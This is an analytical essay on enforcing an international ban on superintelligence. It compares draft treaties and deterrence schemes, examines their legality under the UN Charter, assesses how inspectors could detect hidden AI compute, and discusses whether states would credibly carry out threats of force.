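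A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, the remaining members could still enforce the ban by attacking the project.

### From a complaint to an airstrike

Under MIRI's agreement, a member that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agreement's Executive Council can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

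Except in an emergency, members may use force only after trying measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

Many arms treaties leave threats of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state the threat because they think a clear one deters better, and because doing so lets them set limits on the use of force. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that clarity could prevent a war from starting because a government did not believe the others would act. An explicit threat could also discourage governments from signing, since each would be agreeing in advance to attacks on its own soil.

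### Deterrence without a ban

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on mutual sabotage instead of a treaty. They argue that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

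Unlike nuclear retaliation, which comes after an attack, this sabotage would have to come before the project was finished. The penalty would also be much smaller than the destruction of a country, because a state that tried and failed might lose little more than the project. If G is 100 and L is only 10, qr must exceed 0.91, so the sabotage would have to be almost certain. But a government may be much more willing to launch a cyberattack than to start a war, which would raise r.

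This approach leaves states free to keep developing AI as long as none pulls too far ahead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) also allows development to continue, but under a formal deal. The scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies publish their research methods, and firms in several countries stay at a similar level.

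The penalty in Plan A is the loss of computing power, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which sets out the ideas of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head. If the deal breaks down, the two sides would destroy the computing power built since it began, for example through kill switches that each holds over the other's data centres. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Some data centres would also be within easy reach of the other side, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

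The gain from cheating on such a deal could grow every year. Companies in the scenario may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a cheat could use all the banned techniques almost at once, on far more chips than existed when the deal began. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, warns that a race after the deal collapsed could be faster and more dangerous than one without any deal. The added danger would matter little if the original race was 99% likely to end in extinction, but a great deal if slow progress would have kept that risk to 10%. MIRI's agreement reduces this problem by banning much of the research itself, although that ban would be harder to police.

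### Who decides, and what sets off an attack

The proposals differ most over who can order an attack and on what grounds.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay | The allied states, by no stated procedure | A chip cluster in a country outside the agreement | The data centre |
| If Anyone Builds It | Any member, with later review by a 15-seat council | Credible evidence of a project that breaks the limits, or is about to | Chips and AI facilities |
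| Scher and colleagues | Any member, with later review by the United States and China | The same | The same |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Each rival for itself | A bid for dominance | The project, including its data centres |
| AI Futures Project | The United States or China | A breakdown of the deal | Computing power added since the deal, on both sides |

The council in the book's draft has five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected countries. It decides most questions by majority vote, so no great power has a veto. MIRI's council begins with only the United States and China, and both must agree before it acts. If either country accused the other of cheating, the accused country could block any finding against it. The accuser could then attack on its own authority, because any member may do so, and could afterwards block a finding that the attack was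 unjustified.

MIRI's agreement would therefore leave each of those two countries to judge the other, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to do without an agreement. But it would have the advantage of giving them an agreed limit to judge by. The two could also act together quickly against a third country, without having to win a vote.

If any member may attack, a state with an old grievance could use the treaty against its neighbour by claiming to have found credible evidence of a forbidden project in the neighbour's data centres. Both drafts provide for a review, but only after the attack. Requiring approval beforehand would prevent more abuses, but it might take time that the members did not have, and under MIRI's version it would completely protect the two strongest members from attack.

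Breaking a limit on training is a much clearer trigger for force than making a bid for dominance. Under both drafts, unauthorised AI development that breaks their limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose, so states don't have to argue about intentions. A training run smaller than DeepSeek-R1's could therefore justify force in principle, although the attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. A low limit leaves more time to respond, but a threat to go to war over a minor breach is harder to believe.

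Plan A leaves more to bargaining. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. American regulators think it is too dangerous, and Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes before one side destroys the other's computers. In nuclear deterrence, the review argues, radar can show that missiles are on their way, whereas the sign of danger in AI might be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

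The AI Futures Project replied that it had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better procedure, but that openness combined with the threat already improved on the present situation. That may be true, but the objection is serious for deterrence because a state can avoid a penalty only if it knows what triggers it. A state that expects a penalty whatever it does has no reason to comply.

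Under Plan A, the enforcer would also lose its own new computing power. This could discourage false accusations, but it also makes a state slower to act on true ones. The review notes that the losses might be unequal. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's did, China might gain from destroying both sides' computers even when nobody had cheated. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that exposed data centres could tempt a state to strike first during a false alarm, before it lost the chance. Hidden nuclear forces avoid this problem because they survive an attack, so a state can wait before using them.

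### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. The threat in an AI treaty is therefore legal only if the attack it threatens would be. The Charter makes two exceptions to the ban that might apply.

One legal basis for a strike is the Security Council's approval, which Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows once the Council finds a threat to the peace. The Council need not wait for an attack, so it could decide that building a superintelligence was such a threat. Its approval would be the safest legal basis, provided no permanent member vetoed it.

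The other exception is self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept that a state may act just before an attack, when it has no time or other means left to prevent it. Fewer accept force against a more distant danger. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

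Both draft treaties cite Article 51 and claim that self-defence may require striking before a superintelligence exists. This is a very broad reading of the article, since training an AI system is not an armed attack and its makers may intend no harm. The best argument for the claim is that defence may be impossible once the system exists, so the last chance to act comes before any attack. That argument is fairly persuasive for a project close to success, but much less so for an illegal training run years away from superintelligence.

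States can also agree to foreign force on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in member states to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Under the drafts, members make a similar promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression. Lawyers disagree about whether such advance consent still counts if the government later objects. Article 103 of the UN Charter also makes a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other treaty.

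A treaty cannot bind a country that has not consented to it. If members bombed that country's data centres without a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's approval, it would have the right to defend itself, and its allies could lawfully help. Members also could not simply force it to sign, because international law treats an agreement obtained by an unlawful threat of force as void.

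Milder measures face fewer legal obstacles. A state may generally refuse to sell chips to another state or buy its AI services, unless it has promised otherwise in a trade agreement. Cyber sabotage falls between these refusals and military force. Many governments hold that a cyberattack counts as force if it does as much damage as a bomb, and even one that does less may violate the target's sovereignty.

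## Can inspectors catch a concealed violation in time?

A threat of force can deter a state from violating the treaty only if other states would discover the violation before it succeeds. In the previous section, a state that thought its survival was at stake would comply only if its chance of being both caught and punished was above 71%. Even if punishment were certain, inspectors would have to catch more than 71% of violations early enough for a response to matter.

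Inspectors' chances depend on what they are looking for. A factory for advanced chips, which is enormous and stays in one place, is easier to find than an idea for training a model more cheaply, which may fit on a page.

### Factories, chips and large data centres

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory. Inspectors at these companies' plants could count new chips and follow each one to its destination. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if this failed, governments could halt production altogether, because there are so few plants to close.

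Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Epoch has identified the buildings that house just 15% of all the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

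Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and must shed the heat, usually through cooling towers or large chillers. Such a site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level.

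A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a building with 100 chips has no distinctive features on the outside. Inspectors would also have more candidates to check at smaller sizes, since 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 that draw more than 10 megawatts. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study using public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to see smaller sites. But if a government is trying to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

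Electricity records can narrow the search because data centres, unlike most commercial buildings, use nearly the same amount of power day and night. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

### How long does a violation take?

Four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set strict limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach a given total, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

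| Size of the training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could break the lowest limit within a month. Such a breach would not necessarily be dangerous, since companies have already trained many larger models without disaster. Inspectors have until the project reaches a dangerous level to find it, but nobody knows what that level is.

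The longer a project runs, the more likely inspectors are to catch it, because each month gives them another chance. If they have a 20% chance of discovering a project each month, they catch 49% of projects that last three months and 88% of those that last nine and a half. To catch 71%, they need about five and a half months. A new project also has to obtain chips and staff before it trains anything, which gives inspectors some extra time.

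### Ideas, purposes and copied models

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same data centre can train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. A treaty that limits the size of a computation is therefore easier to check than one that limits its purpose.

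Internal deployment is especially hard to detect. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a company's use of a model for its own research looks much like a customer's use of it. Inspectors would have to know which model was running and what people were asking it to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using software to read the requests and responses and flag forbidden research, as AI companies already flag some kinds of misuse. This would work only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

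A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that someone can copy without removing the original. Scher, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, doubts that AI companies could stop a well-equipped state from stealing a model. But a copy still needs chips to run on, so a good chip register would limit how much work a stolen model could do.

AI research leaves inspectors even less evidence to find. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft agreement would require a declaration only at twice that capacity, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

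Inspectors have two advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a serious project eventually needs a bigger site. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands, so inspectors also know roughly whom to interview. This second advantage would disappear if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any people.

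Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This estimate seems plausible for companies and universities, which depend on investors and the law. It applies less to a secret government project, since the government would not prosecute its own staff.

### Which checks already exist?

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, which rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. Scher and Ansari describe individual methods in more detail, and the table summarises the main ones.

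| Check | What inspectors could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where the large data centres are | In use |
| Electricity records | Which buildings draw heavy, steady power | In use, but with unknown error rates |
| Visits | How many chips a site has and whether they are running | Ready, if the host consents |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage | Whether a secret project exists | Ready, but with unknown success rates |
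| Chip register | Who holds each new chip | Needs engineering |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims | Needs engineering |
| Sensors and network taps | Whether the declared work explains all the activity | Needs research |
| Reports from the chips | How much computing they have done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research |

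A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity and record its movements from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

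Reports from the chips would be more informative. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, and it has a secure area that can confirm what software it is running. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not for policing a treaty. The secure area also does not yet work across many chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop metering that a treaty could rely on, and that the metering would take another four years to become widespread. A government with two years' warning of a rival's deployment would therefore have to detect violations without it.

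Proof of training works more like an audit. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors repeat the training between copies for a few randomly chosen intervals to check that they get the same result. If the records for 5% of the intervals were false, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would also compare the total computing in the declared runs with what the site's chips could have done, to look for undeclared runs. Researchers have not yet shown that such methods are secure and efficient enough for large models.

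*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are the chips' own security features, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Combining layers can help a lot. If three independent methods each catch 40% of violations, together they catch about 78%.

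But all three technical layers work only at sites that inspectors know about, so the chance of finding a secret site depends on people, satellites and spies. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the best ways to find them.

A whistleblower is more likely to expose a violation if more people know about it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 staff has a 92% chance of being exposed within the year, and one with 50 staff has a 22% chance. A government would presumably lower these chances by choosing loyal staff, but rewards and protection for whistleblowers could raise them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an AI treaty,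 Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

On-site inspections require no new technology. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the other member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. An AI treaty would probably need routine visits as well, so that asking for a visit would not amount to an accusation.

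### How better algorithms weaken a limit on computing

If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of 27 in three years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will fall by a factor of 216 over the same period. The table applies these rates to a system that would take 100,000 chips nine and a half months to train today.

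| Years from now | Chips needed if the factor is 3 | Chips needed if the factor is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |

The project would need fewer than 10,000 chips, the level at which satellites start to miss data centres, after about two years at the slower rate or 15 months at the faster one. If a hidden site has 10,000 chips, the same progress shortens the training instead. A run that would take eight years today would take three and a half months after three years at the slower rate, or two weeks at the faster one. With a 20% chance of discovery each month, inspectors would catch 54% of the three-and-a-half-month runs and 9% of the two-week runs.

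The slower rate is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. The uncertainty range is 1.8 to 5.3, so a factor of six is pessimistic. But the data end in 2023 and do not cover later gains from training models to reason at length, so the present rate could be higher.

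Some considerations favour the inspectors. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important improvements help small and large training runs by different amounts, so the average rate may not apply to a small hidden site. If a register tracks new chips, hidden sites will also have to use old ones.

A ban on research, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, could slow the erosion. If the yearly factor fell to 1.5, the project in the table would stay above 10,000 chips for more than five and a half years. But the ban has to cover small experiments, which are the hardest to find. The treaty could also lower its limit as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search is the first part of verification to fail, and that counting new chips and monitoring known sites remain feasible for longer.

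### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

An inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but what inspectors learn may help their government defeat the inspected state in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. If no level of access can prove compliance without endangering the inspected state, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a treaty. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the great-power rivalries between the world wars, the superpower rivalry of the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991.

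RAND's model can be used to estimate how much exposure a state might tolerate. When the danger from racing, c, was 1, each state's payoff was 6 from mutual restraint and 5 from a mutual race. It would therefore reject a treaty if the security it lost through inspections lowered its payoff by more than 1. When c was 3, the payoff from a mutual race was only 3, so a state could accept a loss of up to 3. Because the tolerable loss depends on how much a government fears the race, one that thinks the danger is small may reject the access its rival demands even if it has nothing to hide.

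AI inspections could expose two kinds of secret. An inspector who reads a company's code might learn how to train a better model, which would hurt the leading country more than the one behind. Scher and colleagues count such leaks among the risks of their own agreement. Inspectors would also learn where a country's data centres are and how they get their power. If the treaty permits air strikes on data centres, a country that declares all of its sites also gives other countries a list of targets.

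The first kind of secret may be easier to protect. Cryptographers have developed ways for one party to run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it did so correctly, while revealing only the result. The United States and China could use these methods to check each other's compliance without exposing their secrets, according to Lawfare. For example, the program might report only that a training run stayed below the limit. But such a proof would not cover computing at undeclared sites, and both governments would have to trust the equipment that produced it.

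Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They argue that verification has worked under those conditions in the past. A very large training run is distinctive, but separation seems doubtful now that the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI services to millions of customers. Inspecting their data centres means inspecting an important part of the economy. A simple limit on size would reduce the problem, because an inspector can count chips and measure power without reading any code.

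### What happens when the alarm is false?

No check is perfectly accurate, and violations are probably rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, and 2% of them are violating the treaty. The inspectors' equipment raises an alarm at 80% of the sites with violations and 5% of the sites without them.

| | Sites | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | 20 | 16 |
| Innocent | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 |

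Only 16 of the 65 alarms are true, or about 25%. A coalition that bombed a site at every alarm would hit an innocent one three times out of four. The equipment is fairly accurate, but innocent sites outnumber guilty ones 49 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If only two sites in 1,000 were guilty, about 3% of alarms would be true.

Real error rates are mostly unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. Software that classifies computing tasks has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody in those tests was trying to mislead it. If it misjudged 5% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones, 28% of its alarms in the example would be correct.

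If a coalition requires a second check before it acts, it can remove most of the false alarms, but it will miss more violators. If inspectors tested the 65 suspicious sites again with an independent method of the same accuracy, they would get about 13 true alarms and two or three false ones, so 84% would be true. But they would catch only 64% of all violations instead of 80%, which is below the 71% needed to deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake.

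The best response to an alarm is therefore usually to visit the site. In the example, inspectors would make 65 visits, find 16 violations and clear 49 innocent sites, causing some embarrassment. But an innocent state might refuse a visit to protect its secrets, and other states would have to guess why. A treaty can make refusal itself a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but a government that attacked over a refusal might still be attacking an innocent country.

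Time pressure makes mistakes more likely. If a hidden project could finish in two weeks, the five days that MIRI's draft allows for answering an accusation would take more than a third of that time. A coalition might then act on the first alarm.

### Why some cheating survives inspection

Inspections cost money, and inspectors who never find anything are tempted to do fewer of them. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. In the example below, the state gains 10 from cheating and loses 40 if caught, as in the previous section. An inspection costs the inspecting body 1 and always finds any violation, and the body loses 20 if it misses one.

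| | Inspectors visit | Inspectors stay away |
|---|---|---|
| The state complies | State 0, inspectors −1 | State 0, inspectors 0 |
| The state cheats | State −40, inspectors −1 | State 10, inspectors −20 |

If the state always complied, the inspectors would save money by staying away. The state would then do better to cheat, so the inspectors would return and the state would go back to complying. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium each side is unpredictable.

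The inspectors have to visit just often enough that the state gains nothing on average by cheating. With these payoffs that is 20% of the time, the same threshold as in the previous section. The state cheats just often enough that the inspectors are indifferent between visiting and staying away. If it cheats with probability s, the inspectors lose 20s on average by staying away and 1 by visiting. These losses are equal when s is 5%. Since the inspectors stay away 80% of the time, the state cheats undetected in 4% of cases.

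A heavier penalty does not reduce cheating in this game. If the state loses 90 instead of 40 when inspectors catch it, they need to visit only 10% of the time, and the state still cheats 5% of the time. Cheaper inspections do reduce cheating, which falls to 1% if a visit costs 0.2 instead of 1. Cheating also falls if the inspectors care more about missed violations. If the inspecting government regarded a missed violation as 1,000 times worse than the cost of a visit, the state would cheat only 0.1% of the time.

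The inspectors can do better still by committing in advance to how often they will visit. If they have to visit slightly more than 20% of the time, whatever they expect to find, the state does better by always complying. A treaty could commit them by fixing the number of visits and funding them several years ahead. The treaty's members would then have to keep paying for inspections that found nothing, and a parliament looking for savings might object.

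### Is breakout too easy?

Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty because he thinks breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. A country that cheats on a nuclear treaty by building a few extra warheads gains little if its rival already has thousands, but a country that builds a superintelligence first might win outright. A lead of a few months could be enough.

A government could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting to train in data centres it had already declared. A million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Other states would know at once but would have only that month to agree on a response and carry it out. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a monitored site as a reliable last resort, but a government that has taken back control of the building can switch the power on again.

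Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest against a treaty that leaves huge data centres running and halts development just short of superintelligence, because one more training run might be enough to reach it. The objection is weaker if the halt comes earlier, because a violator would then need several rounds of research and training, and each would give other countries more time to respond. Dismantling chips or leaving them without power would add further delay, but a country that did this would also lose the chips' ordinary uses.

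David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, doubts that anyone could check China's compliance. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted AI with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry, in which he thought verification had been possible.

This is largely true today. No treaty gives American inspectors access to Chinese data centres. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, in The Indian Express, explains that China's regulators can examine training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public, but current rules give no independent outsider a continuing presence inside a laboratory. Chinese regulators may also lack the independence to enforce a treaty, according to the forum post *Local detours on a narrow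 path*. But the same post notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese officials, so foreign inspection there is conceivable.

The United States would also have trouble proving its own compliance. No federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Even if companies had to report, self-reporting does not replace outside checks, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A social media account linked to Chinese state media has demanded that the United States first show that safety rules work on its own companies.

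Sacks's statement is too strong as a claim about what is possible. Satellites can look for large data centres without China's permission, and most of the world's advanced chips pass through a few factories outside China. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, used pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still concluded that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

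The narrow supply chain is the best answer to Sacks, but it has two weaknesses. It helps inspectors track new chips but not the millions already sold, and every month without a register adds to the number they would later have to find. The supply chain may also not stay narrow. China has its own chipmakers, such as SMIC, and inspectors would need China's consent to count chips there. Hardware checks depend on the supply chain staying concentrated, and Ansari warns that it may do so only for about as long as the checks take to develop.

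## Would a state carry out the threat against another major power?

If inspectors caught China or the United States training a forbidden system, the other members would have to decide whether to carry out their threat. They risked little by making it, because they would not have to act on it if it worked. Carrying it out against a nuclear power could harm them more than the violation would, and the violator would have known this before it cheated.

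In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the troops would defend France. A threat to defend one's own territory is believable without any effort, but a country has to work to make others believe it would fight a nuclear power over something abroad, because it might prefer to back down when the time came.

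A rough calculation shows when a state would gain by bombing a rival's data centre. Suppose the state rates the harm from a nuclear exchange at 100, and the strike has a 20% chance of starting one. The expected harm from striking is then 20. If the strike removes only half of the danger from the rival's project, because the rival can rebuild, the state gains only if it rates that danger above 40 on the same scale. A project close to superintelligence might be that dangerous, but an illegal training run years away from it probably would not be. The threat is therefore least believable early in a violation, when a strike would leave the most time to spare.

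Supporters of enforcement, such as Yudkowsky, answer that a government would act if it believed a superintelligence would kill its own people. A simple expected-loss calculation supports this, but only if the belief is fairly strong. Suppose the government counts extinction as a loss of 500. If it thinks the rival's project has a 20% chance of causing extinction, the expected loss is 100, which is enough to make a strike worthwhile. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is only 25 and the government does better to hold back. For the threat to deter the rival, the rival must also know that the government considers the risk high enough to justify a strike.

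The lecture notes *Credible commitments* argue that a threat can be credible even if it would not hurt the target more than the state carrying it out. Schelling gives the example of pedestrians who stop lorries by walking in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more. In the calculation above, the enforcing state compares what it would lose by striking with the danger of not striking, and the target's losses are not part of that comparison.

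### Making it hard to back down

Schelling's main remedy is to give up the option of retreating. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and its enemy can see that. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island he held near the Chinese mainland. They would have been so hard to evacuate under fire that they would have had to fight if China attacked, and the United States would probably have had to help them. A public promise also discourages retreat, though less strongly, because a state that breaks one loses credibility in its other disputes.

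An AI treaty could make its response automatic, but this would be dangerous when alarms are unreliable. In the previous section's example, three in four alarms were false, and an automatic response would turn each false alarm into an attack. Reputation is also a weaker motive for carrying out the threat near the end of a race, because a state that expects superintelligence to settle every later dispute has little use for a reputation.

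The political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist explanations for war* why a state's words alone rarely persuade its rivals. A state that would not fight has a reason to say that it would, so its rivals discount what it says. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it could not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning made little difference. To send a convincing signal, a state has to accept a loss or risk that a bluffer would not.

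A government could make its threat more credible by restraining its own AI development. If a state closes its largest AI projects and gives up the profits and military benefits, other states have some reason to believe it fears superintelligence enough to use force to prevent it. They have reason to doubt a state that is still racing, and Trump's rejection of a slowdown would make an American threat of this kind hard to believe at present.

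### Why compliance has to bring safety

Schelling adds a second condition, which is that the target must believe it will be safe if it complies. "The object of a threat is to give somebody a choice," he writes, and "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he thinks that standing still will save him. In "The Diplomacy of Violence," the preceding chapter of the same book, Schelling says that the victim has to know what the other side wants and may also need assurance about what it does not want.

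A threat deters a state less if the state expects that it might be attacked even when it complies. The state that gained 10 from cheating and lost 40 if punished would comply if cheating carried a 20% chance of punishment, but that assumed it would be safe if it complied. If it expects a 25% chance of an attack even when it complies, the required chance of punishment for cheating rises to 40%, and if it expects a 50% chance, to 60%. Schelling points out that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner.

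Assurance is especially difficult to give if the state enforcing the treaty is racing too. If the United States bombed a Chinese project and continued with its own, it would take the lead, and China would have good reason to expect further demands. MIRI's draft agreement requires an attacker to announce what would make it stop, which is a kind of assurance. But China would probably believe the announcement only if its inspectors could see that the equivalent American projects had also stopped.

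Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, from "compellence", which makes someone act or stop. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the side making it usually has to move first. Complying with a compellent threat also looks like surrender, whereas a state that has been deterred can say it never wanted to act. Because the leading AI projects are already running, an ultimatum to close them would be compellence. If both powers agreed to close them, the threat would only have to deter either power from reopening them, which is easier.

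The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both kinds of threat. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, but the warning failed, perhaps because it was unclear or because Moscow did not believe it. President Kennedy then had to get the missiles out. He sent the navy to block Soviet ships rather than bomb the missiles. The blockade could not remove the missiles by itself, but the ships could still turn back, so it left the next dangerous decision to the Soviet side. Schelling thought it lucky that such a move was available. Stopping chip shipments might serve the same purpose against an AI project, though not against one that already had all the chips it needed.

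### A promise the winner cannot make

Because war is destructive, two states can in principle always find a settlement they would both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they may still fight if one of them is about to become stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. He calls this a commitment problem.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year, and each values a year's benefits at 0.9 times the previous year's, so all benefits from now on are worth 10. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and the winner would take everything. Each side would lose 2 by fighting, so war is worth 3 to each (half of 10, minus 2). Sharing equally forever would be worth 5 to each.

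Next year, however, one of the states will have an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 95%. Its rival would then expect to lose 1.5 by fighting, so it would have to let the rising state take everything. The most the rising state can offer today is all of this year's benefits, which are worth 1. Its rival therefore does better by attacking now, although both would have preferred the equal split. The rising state could promise to keep sharing, but its rival knows that nothing would enforce the promise.

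In this example, the declining state attacks to avoid the terms it would otherwise have to accept later. It would do so even without fearing an invasion, and neither state has misjudged the other. The declining state also cannot rely on a grim trigger, the threat to end cooperation permanently after one violation, because a state that has lost for good cannot punish anyone.

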